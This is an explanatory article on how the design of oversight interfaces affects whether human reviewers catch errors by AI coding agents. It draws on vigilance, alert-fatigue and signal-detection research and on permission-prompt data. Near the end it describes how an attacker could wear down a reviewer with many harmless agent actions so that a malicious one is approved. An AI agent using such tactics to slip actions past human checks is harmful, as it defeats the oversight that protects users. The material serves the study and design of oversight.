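# How the Design of Oversight Interfaces Affects Whether Human Reviewers Catch AI Errors

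## What a human reviewer does and how catching errors is measured

In human oversight of an automated system, a person called the reviewer checks what the system proposes or does and can approve, reject, correct or stop it. Airlines, hospitals and social media companies rely on reviewers, as do the makers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or editing files. How many errors a reviewer notices depends partly on skill and effort, and partly on how often the interface requires a decision, what it shows, and how much work it takes to refuse.

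Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it pauses before most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) and waits for the developer to answer. An example approval prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the heading "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to a mode in which an automated check does the reviewing, or reject it.

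The right answer is usually yes. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name, so its safety depends on that file, which the agent may have recently edited. To answer well, the developer has to remember any such edit or check the file. The option to stop asking also has effects beyond the current command, because it saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository.

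### Four settings and four tasks

Most of the evidence about reviewers comes from older kinds of work. In aviation and drone control, a computer does much of the flying while an operator supervises, sometimes watching several vehicles at once. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes pilots whose job has become monitoring for failures in systems that may fail once in 10 million hours of use.

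Content moderators on social media platforms decide whether posts break the rules, often after a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) has flagged them. Cases arrive quickly, and many require judgement.

In clinical decision support, software analyzes a scan or a prescription and suggests a diagnosis or raises an alert, which the clinician accepts or overrides. The clinician also has other evidence, such as an examination of the patient, and is responsible for the decision either way.

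AI agents that ask for permission are the newest setting for human review. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can edit files and run commands inside its working folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run commands that need the network. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who answers these requests is usually also the agent's user. Unlike a moderator, whose job is to review, a developer reviews the agent's requests while trying to finish other work.

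Across these settings, "oversight" covers four tasks. One is approving an action before it happens, as the developer does above. Engineers call this management by consent. The machine acts only after a person agrees, so if the reviewer steps away, the only consequence is a delay.

Under management by exception, the reviewer can veto during an action, but the machine acts unless the reviewer objects. Silence therefore counts as approval, and an absent reviewer lets every error through. A stop button is easy to install, but people can easily overestimate how much control it gives them. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) say it is a mistake to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

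An operator watching a stream of information, such as a radar scope, a flight display or an agent's running log, has to notice without being prompted that there is something to decide.

A reviewer can check an agent's work after it is finished. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a company whose research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning. The reviewer can take time to examine and test these changes, but any irreversible actions the agent took along the way have already happened. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' mistakes.

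Changing a default setting can change what a reviewer does. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A developer who used to approve commands one at a time now mostly checks results. The approval prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

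### Why the approval rate says so little

The approval rate is the easiest thing to measure about reviewers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

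If 99 commands in 100 are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are missing errors. The comparison with plans doesn't show this either, because a developer can reject a plan for taking the wrong approach, which is presumably a much more common fault than being dangerous.

The trouble is that an approval rate mixes three quantities. Write *p* for the share of items that are harmful, *H* for the catch rate (the share of harmful items that the reviewer refuses) and *F* for the false alarm rate (the share of sound items that the reviewer refuses). Then:

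approval rate = 1 − [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

When the share of harmful items, *p*, is small, the catch rate, *H*, has little effect on the overall approval rate. If 2% of items are harmful, raising a reviewer's catch rate from 10% to 80% lowers the approval rate by only 1.4 percentage points. A slight difference in how often reviewers reject sound items is enough to hide that change.

Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets put forward in 1954, pulls the quantities apart. It supposes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Harmful items give more of it on average than sound ones, but both vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer refuses whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

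*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84, and *z*(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves. When *d′* is zero, the reviewer refuses harmful and sound items equally often. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to refuse.

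Take two invented reviewers, Ana and Ben. Each sees the same 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful, and each approves 970.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands refused (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
| Sound commands refused (of 980) | 14 | 28 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate, *H* | 80% | 10% |
| False alarm rate, *F* | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.84 + 2.19 = 3.03 | −1.28 + 1.90 = 0.62 |
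| Criterion, *c* | 0.67 | 1.59 |

Ben lets through 18 harmful commands and Ana lets through four. Ben also refuses twice as many sound commands as Ana does. A manager who saw only their approval rates would think the two were interchangeable.

Now suppose Ana gets used to everything being fine. She can still tell sound commands from harmful ones as well as before, so *d′* stays at 3.03, but she wants stronger evidence before she refuses, and *c* rises to 1.5. Her catch rate drops to about 51%. She now misses ten harmful commands instead of four, and refuses about one sound command instead of 14. A clearer display would help Ben a lot, but Ana's problem is that she has become less willing to refuse.

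In practice, *H* is the hard number to get because an approval log does not record which of the approved commands were harmful. Someone has to judge them afterward, or else include a known error in what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did in an experiment with paid testers.

### Four ways of missing an error

Time on watch is the oldest known reason for a falling catch rate. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of the blips on their scopes the longer a patrol went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then built a laboratory version of the job.

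Shalev describes the clock test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. Some watched for an hour, others for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

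Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. This decline in detecting rare signals during a period of watching is called the vigilance decrement. The break restored accuracy completely. In another version of the test, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Detection rose sharply when it arrived. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats the call as a helpful interruption and adds that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Later experiments found that the decrement is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

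Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people stop seeing signals as a watch goes on or stop reporting them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that people adopted a stricter criterion without losing sensitivity, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity declined. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell over time in most of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that modern tasks produce hardly any false alarms. When the false-alarm rate *F* is already close to zero, a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate *H*, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that did not happen. Their critics replied that they had overlooked large parts of the literature. A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for parts of the watch. When Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large data set in 2022,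 evidence for such lapses replaced the evidence for declining sensitivity.

The stricter criterion is the most consistent of these findings. The argument about near-zero false alarm rates matters for anyone computing *d′* from real reviewing work, because good reviewers seldom reject sound items. Swets and Kristofferson advised in 1970 that experiments should aim for false alarm rates above 2%, and Ana's rate is below that.

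Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It is not inherently related to time. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in its discussion of hiring software, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias includes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person does the wrong thing because the machine advised it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the effect among clinicians is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. This is a problem because that advice gives a clinician the least reason to look again.

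*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency by three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. Reliable systems encourage complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The definition's weakness is the "proper rate". Someone who rarely checks a machine that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss the one failure. A missed error alone therefore doesn't prove complacency; one also has to say how often the person should have checked.

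Habituation is the simplest of these processes and the least tied to automation. It means that a response weakens when a stimulus repeats without consequence, as when someone stops hearing a ticking clock. Jane Mackworth proposed in the late 1960s that habituation helps explain the vigilance decrement. The decrement is a measured fall in performance, and habituation is one possible cause of it.

Any of these four problems could lead the developer with the `npm test` prompt to approve a bad command. The developer's attention may have declined after two hours, in which case a break would probably help. Or the developer may be fresh but have seen the same box so many times, perhaps two hundred, that they no longer take in the text, in which case changing how the box looks might help more than a rest. With automation bias, the developer reads the prompt and has seen the altered configuration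 file, but accepts the agent's description anyway. A complacent developer never opens the file, because the agent has been right all week and there is other work to do. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who answer prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In practice, approval fatigue is probably a mixture of these problems, and an approval log can't be used to tell them apart.

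### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation's success makes these problems worse. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She started with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever is easy to specify and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

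Both need skills that operators no longer practice once the process is automated. Manual control gets clumsier without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may make the process oscillate when taking over. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Operators also need a picture of what the process is currently doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Takeovers also demand more skill than usual because something is already wrong. She worried that the plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

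She was blunter about monitoring. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and concluded that watching for unlikely faults is humanly impossible. Mackworth's clock test does not fully support that conclusion, since performance fell by only about a tenth on average after half an hour. She also gave a reason unrelated to fatigue why the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs a computer because the computer decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. No one can verify them in real time, so the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

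Bainbridge based her argument on industrial experience and other people's studies, and ran no experiment of her own. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and call the evidence there emerging. Much of what they cite concerns the use of AI in general, along with developers' own reports of drifting away from the code they are supposed to review. Code reviewers have one advantage over power station operators, which is that they can usually delay a decision while they think. Bainbridge saw one way for people to check a computer's decisions in detail, which was to have the computer use methods and work at a pace the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Applying this to an AI agent would sacrifice much of its appeal if people use it because it works faster than they do.

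## How repeated approval prompts wear down attention

In August 2026, alongside the new default setting for Claude Code, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve a dangerous command. The testers, recruited through a research vendor, worked on a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

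The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so both caught the same 137 and missed the same 110. At these rates, having the testers check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

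Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

### What a 13.6% catch rate means

Calculating *d′* and *c* for the testers also requires a false alarm rate, but Anthropic did not report how many sound commands the testers refused. The closest available figure is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's real users reject. The first three rows below use this figure in place of *F*.

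| | Catch rate, *H* | Assumed false alarm rate, *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% | 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| Early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| After 50 or more prompts, fewer refusals of any kind | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

On these figures, the testers as a group resemble Ben, the weaker of the two invented reviewers, whose *d′* was 0.62. But the calculation is only an illustration. The 3% comes from different people doing different work, and it includes commands that users rejected because they were harmful or because the users had changed their minds about the task. Each tester also judged only one dangerous command, so *d′* here describes the group as a whole. If a seventh of the testers read every prompt and the rest read none, the pooled *d′* would not describe any individual tester.

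The last two rows of the table show that the fall from 17% to 5% fits two explanations, depending on the missing value of *F*, the share of sound commands that testers refused. If *F* stayed at 3%, their sensitivity, or ability to tell good commands from bad, nearly vanished after 50 prompts. If *F* dropped to 0.5%, their sensitivity did not change, and they only became much more reluctant to refuse commands.

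The results also call for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects. A deleted folder would not have hurt them, and a developer with a live database at stake might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and it's hard to say which effect is larger. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product that lets its agent run longer without stopping, and comparing the classifier with the average tester suits that argument. Anthropic conceded in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

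The decline within sessions is the result most relevant to fatigue, but it's the less certain of the two. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic says only that the prompt appeared "partway through" the session, not whether it chose the position at random. If the prompt appeared at a fixed time, say after an hour, the testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts would include more people who click through without reading, because they go faster. That group's catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had faded.

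People can do far better than 13.6% under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, seven of which overreached. The 34 people who answered a prompt for each action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, so they caught about 60%. They had no other task and had seven chances to notice that the agent sometimes went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy coding and met only one bad command. The testers' result is probably a better guide to how people respond to prompts in the middle of other work, as most developers do.

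### Ways around the prompt

Many developers have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as one that admits every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the network as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

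62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns approval prompts off. That figure combines developers who silenced prompts for a single command, such as `npm test`, with those who turned off every prompt. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is less ambiguous. In those sessions, the reviewer's catch rate is zero regardless of how the prompt is designed.

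*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that the user's own review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some did despite the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among the 80, the prompts gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` or `npm test` doesn't show the script that would run, which is where any danger lies. The reports can't be used to estimate how common these problems are, since users who had no trouble had little to report, but they suggest that people abandon prompts partly because reading them seems not to help.

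Anthropic's records show what people clicked, and surveys give some idea of how closely they were reading. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

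Among the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that reviewing code and approving actions are different tasks. Finished code doesn't change while the developer reads it, but to judge an approval prompt, the developer has to predict, often in the middle of a task, an effect that may never show up in the code.

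Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Some unmeasured habit of heavy users seems a likelier explanation than learning about incidents making people careless. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that telling developers about the risks will make them read the prompts.

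The 61% doesn't necessarily indicate careless reviewing, because it includes any developer who approves web lookups without checking them but checks everything else, which may be sensible. Wu and colleagues also relied on self-reports and did not ask about allow-rules.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) got similar answers in *Let the Agent Do It?* when they asked 107 practitioners how they handle approval prompts. Respondents could choose more than one description, and 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer interviewed for the study worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike.

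The respondents may well overstate their own diligence. 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which could mean that people save their attention for the prompts that need it. But six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, although they were different people in a different setting. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have grown less careful is higher than a third.

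*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records to track 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

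Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation because they think reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would also draw fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

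### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Hospitals had this problem well before software developers did. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts in their prescribing and records software, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive so much information, much of it useless, that they can't pick out what matters. The second is desensitization, in which they get used to the alert itself. The cure for overload is to remove useless alerts, while desensitization would call for retiring old alerts or making them look new.

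The study tested two explanations, overload and desensitization, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. If overload was the cause, clinicians who had more alerts, more repeats or more complicated patients should accept a smaller share of their alerts. If desensitization was the cause, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and less often over time.

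The results fit the overload prediction better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats. A repeat was the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and about a quarter of reminders were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Drug warnings were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate almost no room to fall.

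These comparisons are between clinicians, and frequent dismissals may partly cause the repeated reminders rather than result from them. A reminder that a clinician dismisses can come back at the next visit. The researchers also did not check which dismissals were mistakes. A doctor might correctly ignore a vaccine reminder, for example, because the patient had the injection at a pharmacy.

The evidence against desensitization is thin. Only six new reminders ran for long enough to study, and one of them showed an early peak followed by a fall. It concerned flu vaccination for patients over 65, and the fall probably reflected the season, since more patients had already had the vaccine by later in the winter. Ancker and colleagues also cite a contrary 2012 study by Embi and Leonard, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over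 36 weeks. The New York clinicians were already getting thousands of reminders a year, so a new one may have looked like all the others on its first day and produced no early peak in responses.

Both ideas predict that developers will pay less attention to approval prompts as they see more of them, and Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to a designer because if a developer is overloaded with useless questions, changing how the prompt looks won't help much, but not asking about the same harmless command twice might.

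### Warnings that change their appearance

Research on computer security warnings has also examined habituation. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested changes to dialog boxes meant to draw people's eyes to the most important information. In one experiment, people saw the same box many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. A follow-up the next year found that showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed to about a third. Both numbers are close to Anthropic's, probably by coincidence because the tasks were so different, but the pattern is the same.

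Brain responses to security warnings fade within a few repetitions. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each, in random order. They mixed in 20 other screens that appeared only once, to check that any decline came from repetition and not tiredness. Activity in regions that process images kept falling across all six showings. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their response to warnings faded just as fast. Activity rose in areas that other researchers have linked to inattention.

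A person whose brain responds less to a warning may still recognize it at a glance and obey it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore ran two experiments, one on attention and one on behavior. Both compared ordinary warnings with "polymorphic" ones, which change their appearance each time they are shown.

In the first experiment, 15 people viewed warnings in a scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, and another 20 rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. People looked at fewer points on each warning as the repetitions and days went by, but the decline was slower for the warnings that changed. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and changing the warnings' appearance did not improve that recovery.

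In the second experiment, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps a day for 15 weekdays, from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on those permissions before they started. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

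Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed refused 76%. Changing the warnings prevented about two-thirds of the decline. This took 16 designs, half of them animated. Each student in that group saw four designs at a time, with a new set every four days.

Varying the design of the warnings slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% when the design stayed the same and by about 1.2% when it changed. At the slower rate, a person who initially refuses 87% of the time would refuse 55% of the time after roughly 140 warnings. The students would have taken about six weeks to see that many. A developer who gets 50 prompts per session would see them within three sessions, though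 it is a large assumption that the same rate applies to coding agents. The experiment ended after three weeks, so it can't show whether people eventually learn to ignore the variations too.

The students also had an easier job than a developer does, because they were looking for four known phrases and more than a third of their warnings contained one. Nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app, so some may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were false. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation, but argue that it applied equally to both groups and so can't account for the gap between them. As with Anthropic's testers, the published result covers only refusals of risky requests, so it doesn't establish whether the students who saw changing warnings became better at spotting trouble or just more inclined to refuse.

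Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study on security warnings that resemble everyday notifications. People's habit of dismissing the notifications carried over to the warnings, but less so when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. Varying every prompt at random would not have this benefit, because the dangerous one would still look like another variation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers saw only the text of the prompt change, so the dangerous command appeared in the same box as the harmless ones before it. To show it in a different box, the software would first have had to identify it as dangerous.

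## Choosing which actions reach a person

Software that can tell a dangerous command from a harmless one can let the harmless-looking commands run and ask a person only about the rest. Sending an action to a person, instead of letting it run or blocking it automatically, is called escalation. Usually, a program gives each action a risk score, say from 0 to 100, and escalates every action that scores at or above a threshold. With a lower threshold, fewer harmful actions run unseen, but the reviewer has more questions to answer.

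The best threshold for escalating an action to a person depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to interrupting someone over a safe action and 50 to letting a catastrophic one run. If every action is either safe or catastrophic, escalating carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, and letting the action run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance that it is catastrophic. The program should therefore escalate whenever that chance is above 2%. Few programs can be 98% sure that a difficult action is safe. When Turan had a language model score 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost all of them.

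That calculation assumes a reviewer who always answers correctly, however many questions came before.

### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Bayes' rule gives the share of escalated actions that are really harmful. With *p*, as before, for the share of actions that are harmful, write *h* for the share of harmful actions that the program flags and *f* for the share of sound actions that it flags by mistake. Then:

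share of flagged actions that are harmful = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If an agent performs 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a program that flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the sound ones will flag nine harmful actions and about 200 sound ones. Only 4.3% of its alerts will be correct. Flagging all ten harmful actions would raise that share to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.3%. When harm is rare, most alerts are false alarms, and reducing false alarms does the most to make an alert believable.

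Even so, the reviewer is much better off than with no program. There are 209 actions to check instead of 10,000, and one in 23 is harmful instead of one in a thousand, though the reviewer never sees one of the harmful actions. Together, the program and the reviewer stop a fraction *h* × *H* of the harmful actions, where *H* is the reviewer's catch rate for the actions that reach them. Asking the reviewer about every action makes *h* equal to 1. A program that flags 90% of harmful actions is therefore worth having, on safety alone, if it raises *H* by more than a ninth. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so they would have had to refuse a little over 15% of the flagged dangerous commands to stop as many as they would have without the program.

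The figures for hospital drug alerts are close to those in this example. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They judged only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Doctors did not dismiss alerts blindly. They acted on 46% of the relevant alerts, overriding the other 15, and wrongly followed only about 2% of the irrelevant ones.

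The panel rated 92.4% of the doctors' responses as appropriate, but a doctor who ignored every alert would have done about as well. The sample came from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system may well be higher. The panel members also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant. But *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports a similarly low share of relevant alerts in a different setting, where one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors were already dealing with many of the others.

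Results are less consistent across hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that expert panels judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Part of that spread must come from differences between the panels, since many overrides carried a reason such as "will monitor" and each panel had to decide whether to accept it. An override rate alone, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

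It is also unclear how often inappropriate overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five found that inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study that reported such outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study harm was infrequent.

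### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If false alarms only wasted time, a cautious designer might accept them. Turan's argument is that they also use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous action later on. The model expresses this as a reliability, *r*, which is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action after *l* reviews:

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

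The reviewer's capacity, *C*, is the number of reviews they can do before they begin to tire. Up to that point they catch everything. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For a capacity of 25:

| Reviews so far, *l* | Calculation | Reliability, *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 0.5 |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 0.2 |

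Turan then ran the 125 scored actions through the model at every possible threshold. A dangerous action can get through in two ways. It may score below the threshold and run without anyone seeing it, or it may reach the reviewer, who misses it with probability 1 − *r*. Raising the threshold produces more misses of the first kind and fewer of the second. The best threshold minimizes the total.

| Capacity, *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when everything is escalated |
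|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking the reviewer about every action lets 57% of dangerous actions through, while asking about 64% of actions lets 42% through. Asking about fewer actions works better because extra checks can make the reviewer less reliable. The least suspicious action in the queue is almost certainly fine, so checking it gains almost nothing. But if the reviewer is past capacity and their reliability has not yet reached its floor, checking it makes them two points less reliable for everything that follows.

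Turan acknowledges choosing the fatigue curve's slope and floor, as well as the capacities, without fitting any of them to data from real people. In any model where reviewers get worse with each question and the risk score carries some information, asking about everything will tend to be a mistake. The result is best read as showing what follows if reviewers tire in roughly this way.

Some of the model's other assumptions seem unrealistic. It assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session. It also assumes that reviewers never regain their accuracy, although a half-hour break restored it in Mackworth's clock test. By Turan's own labels, 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, including 52 that only called for someone's approval. In ordinary work, reviewers would spend nearly all their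 effort on safe actions, so skipping the review of those actions might help more, but the 42% and 57% figures would not apply.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker could get a malicious action approved by first having the agent propose a long run of harmless ones. With a low threshold that escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 of them are enough to give the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. With a higher threshold that escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it works as well as it does with the low threshold. These results depend on the malicious action itself scoring above the threshold, which becomes less certain as the threshold rises.

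### Sorting alerts by severity

Many clinical systems use two or more alert thresholds, so that minor concerns appear on the screen without interrupting and only serious ones interrupt. The most quoted evidence for this approach is a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, using alerts from 2004. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* recounts that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug interaction alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity and 34% at the one that did not. With only two hospitals, other differences between them could account for some of the gap. The 100% rate is also suspicious, because people choosing freely rarely all make the same choice, and it may mean that the software did not let clinicians proceed after those alerts.

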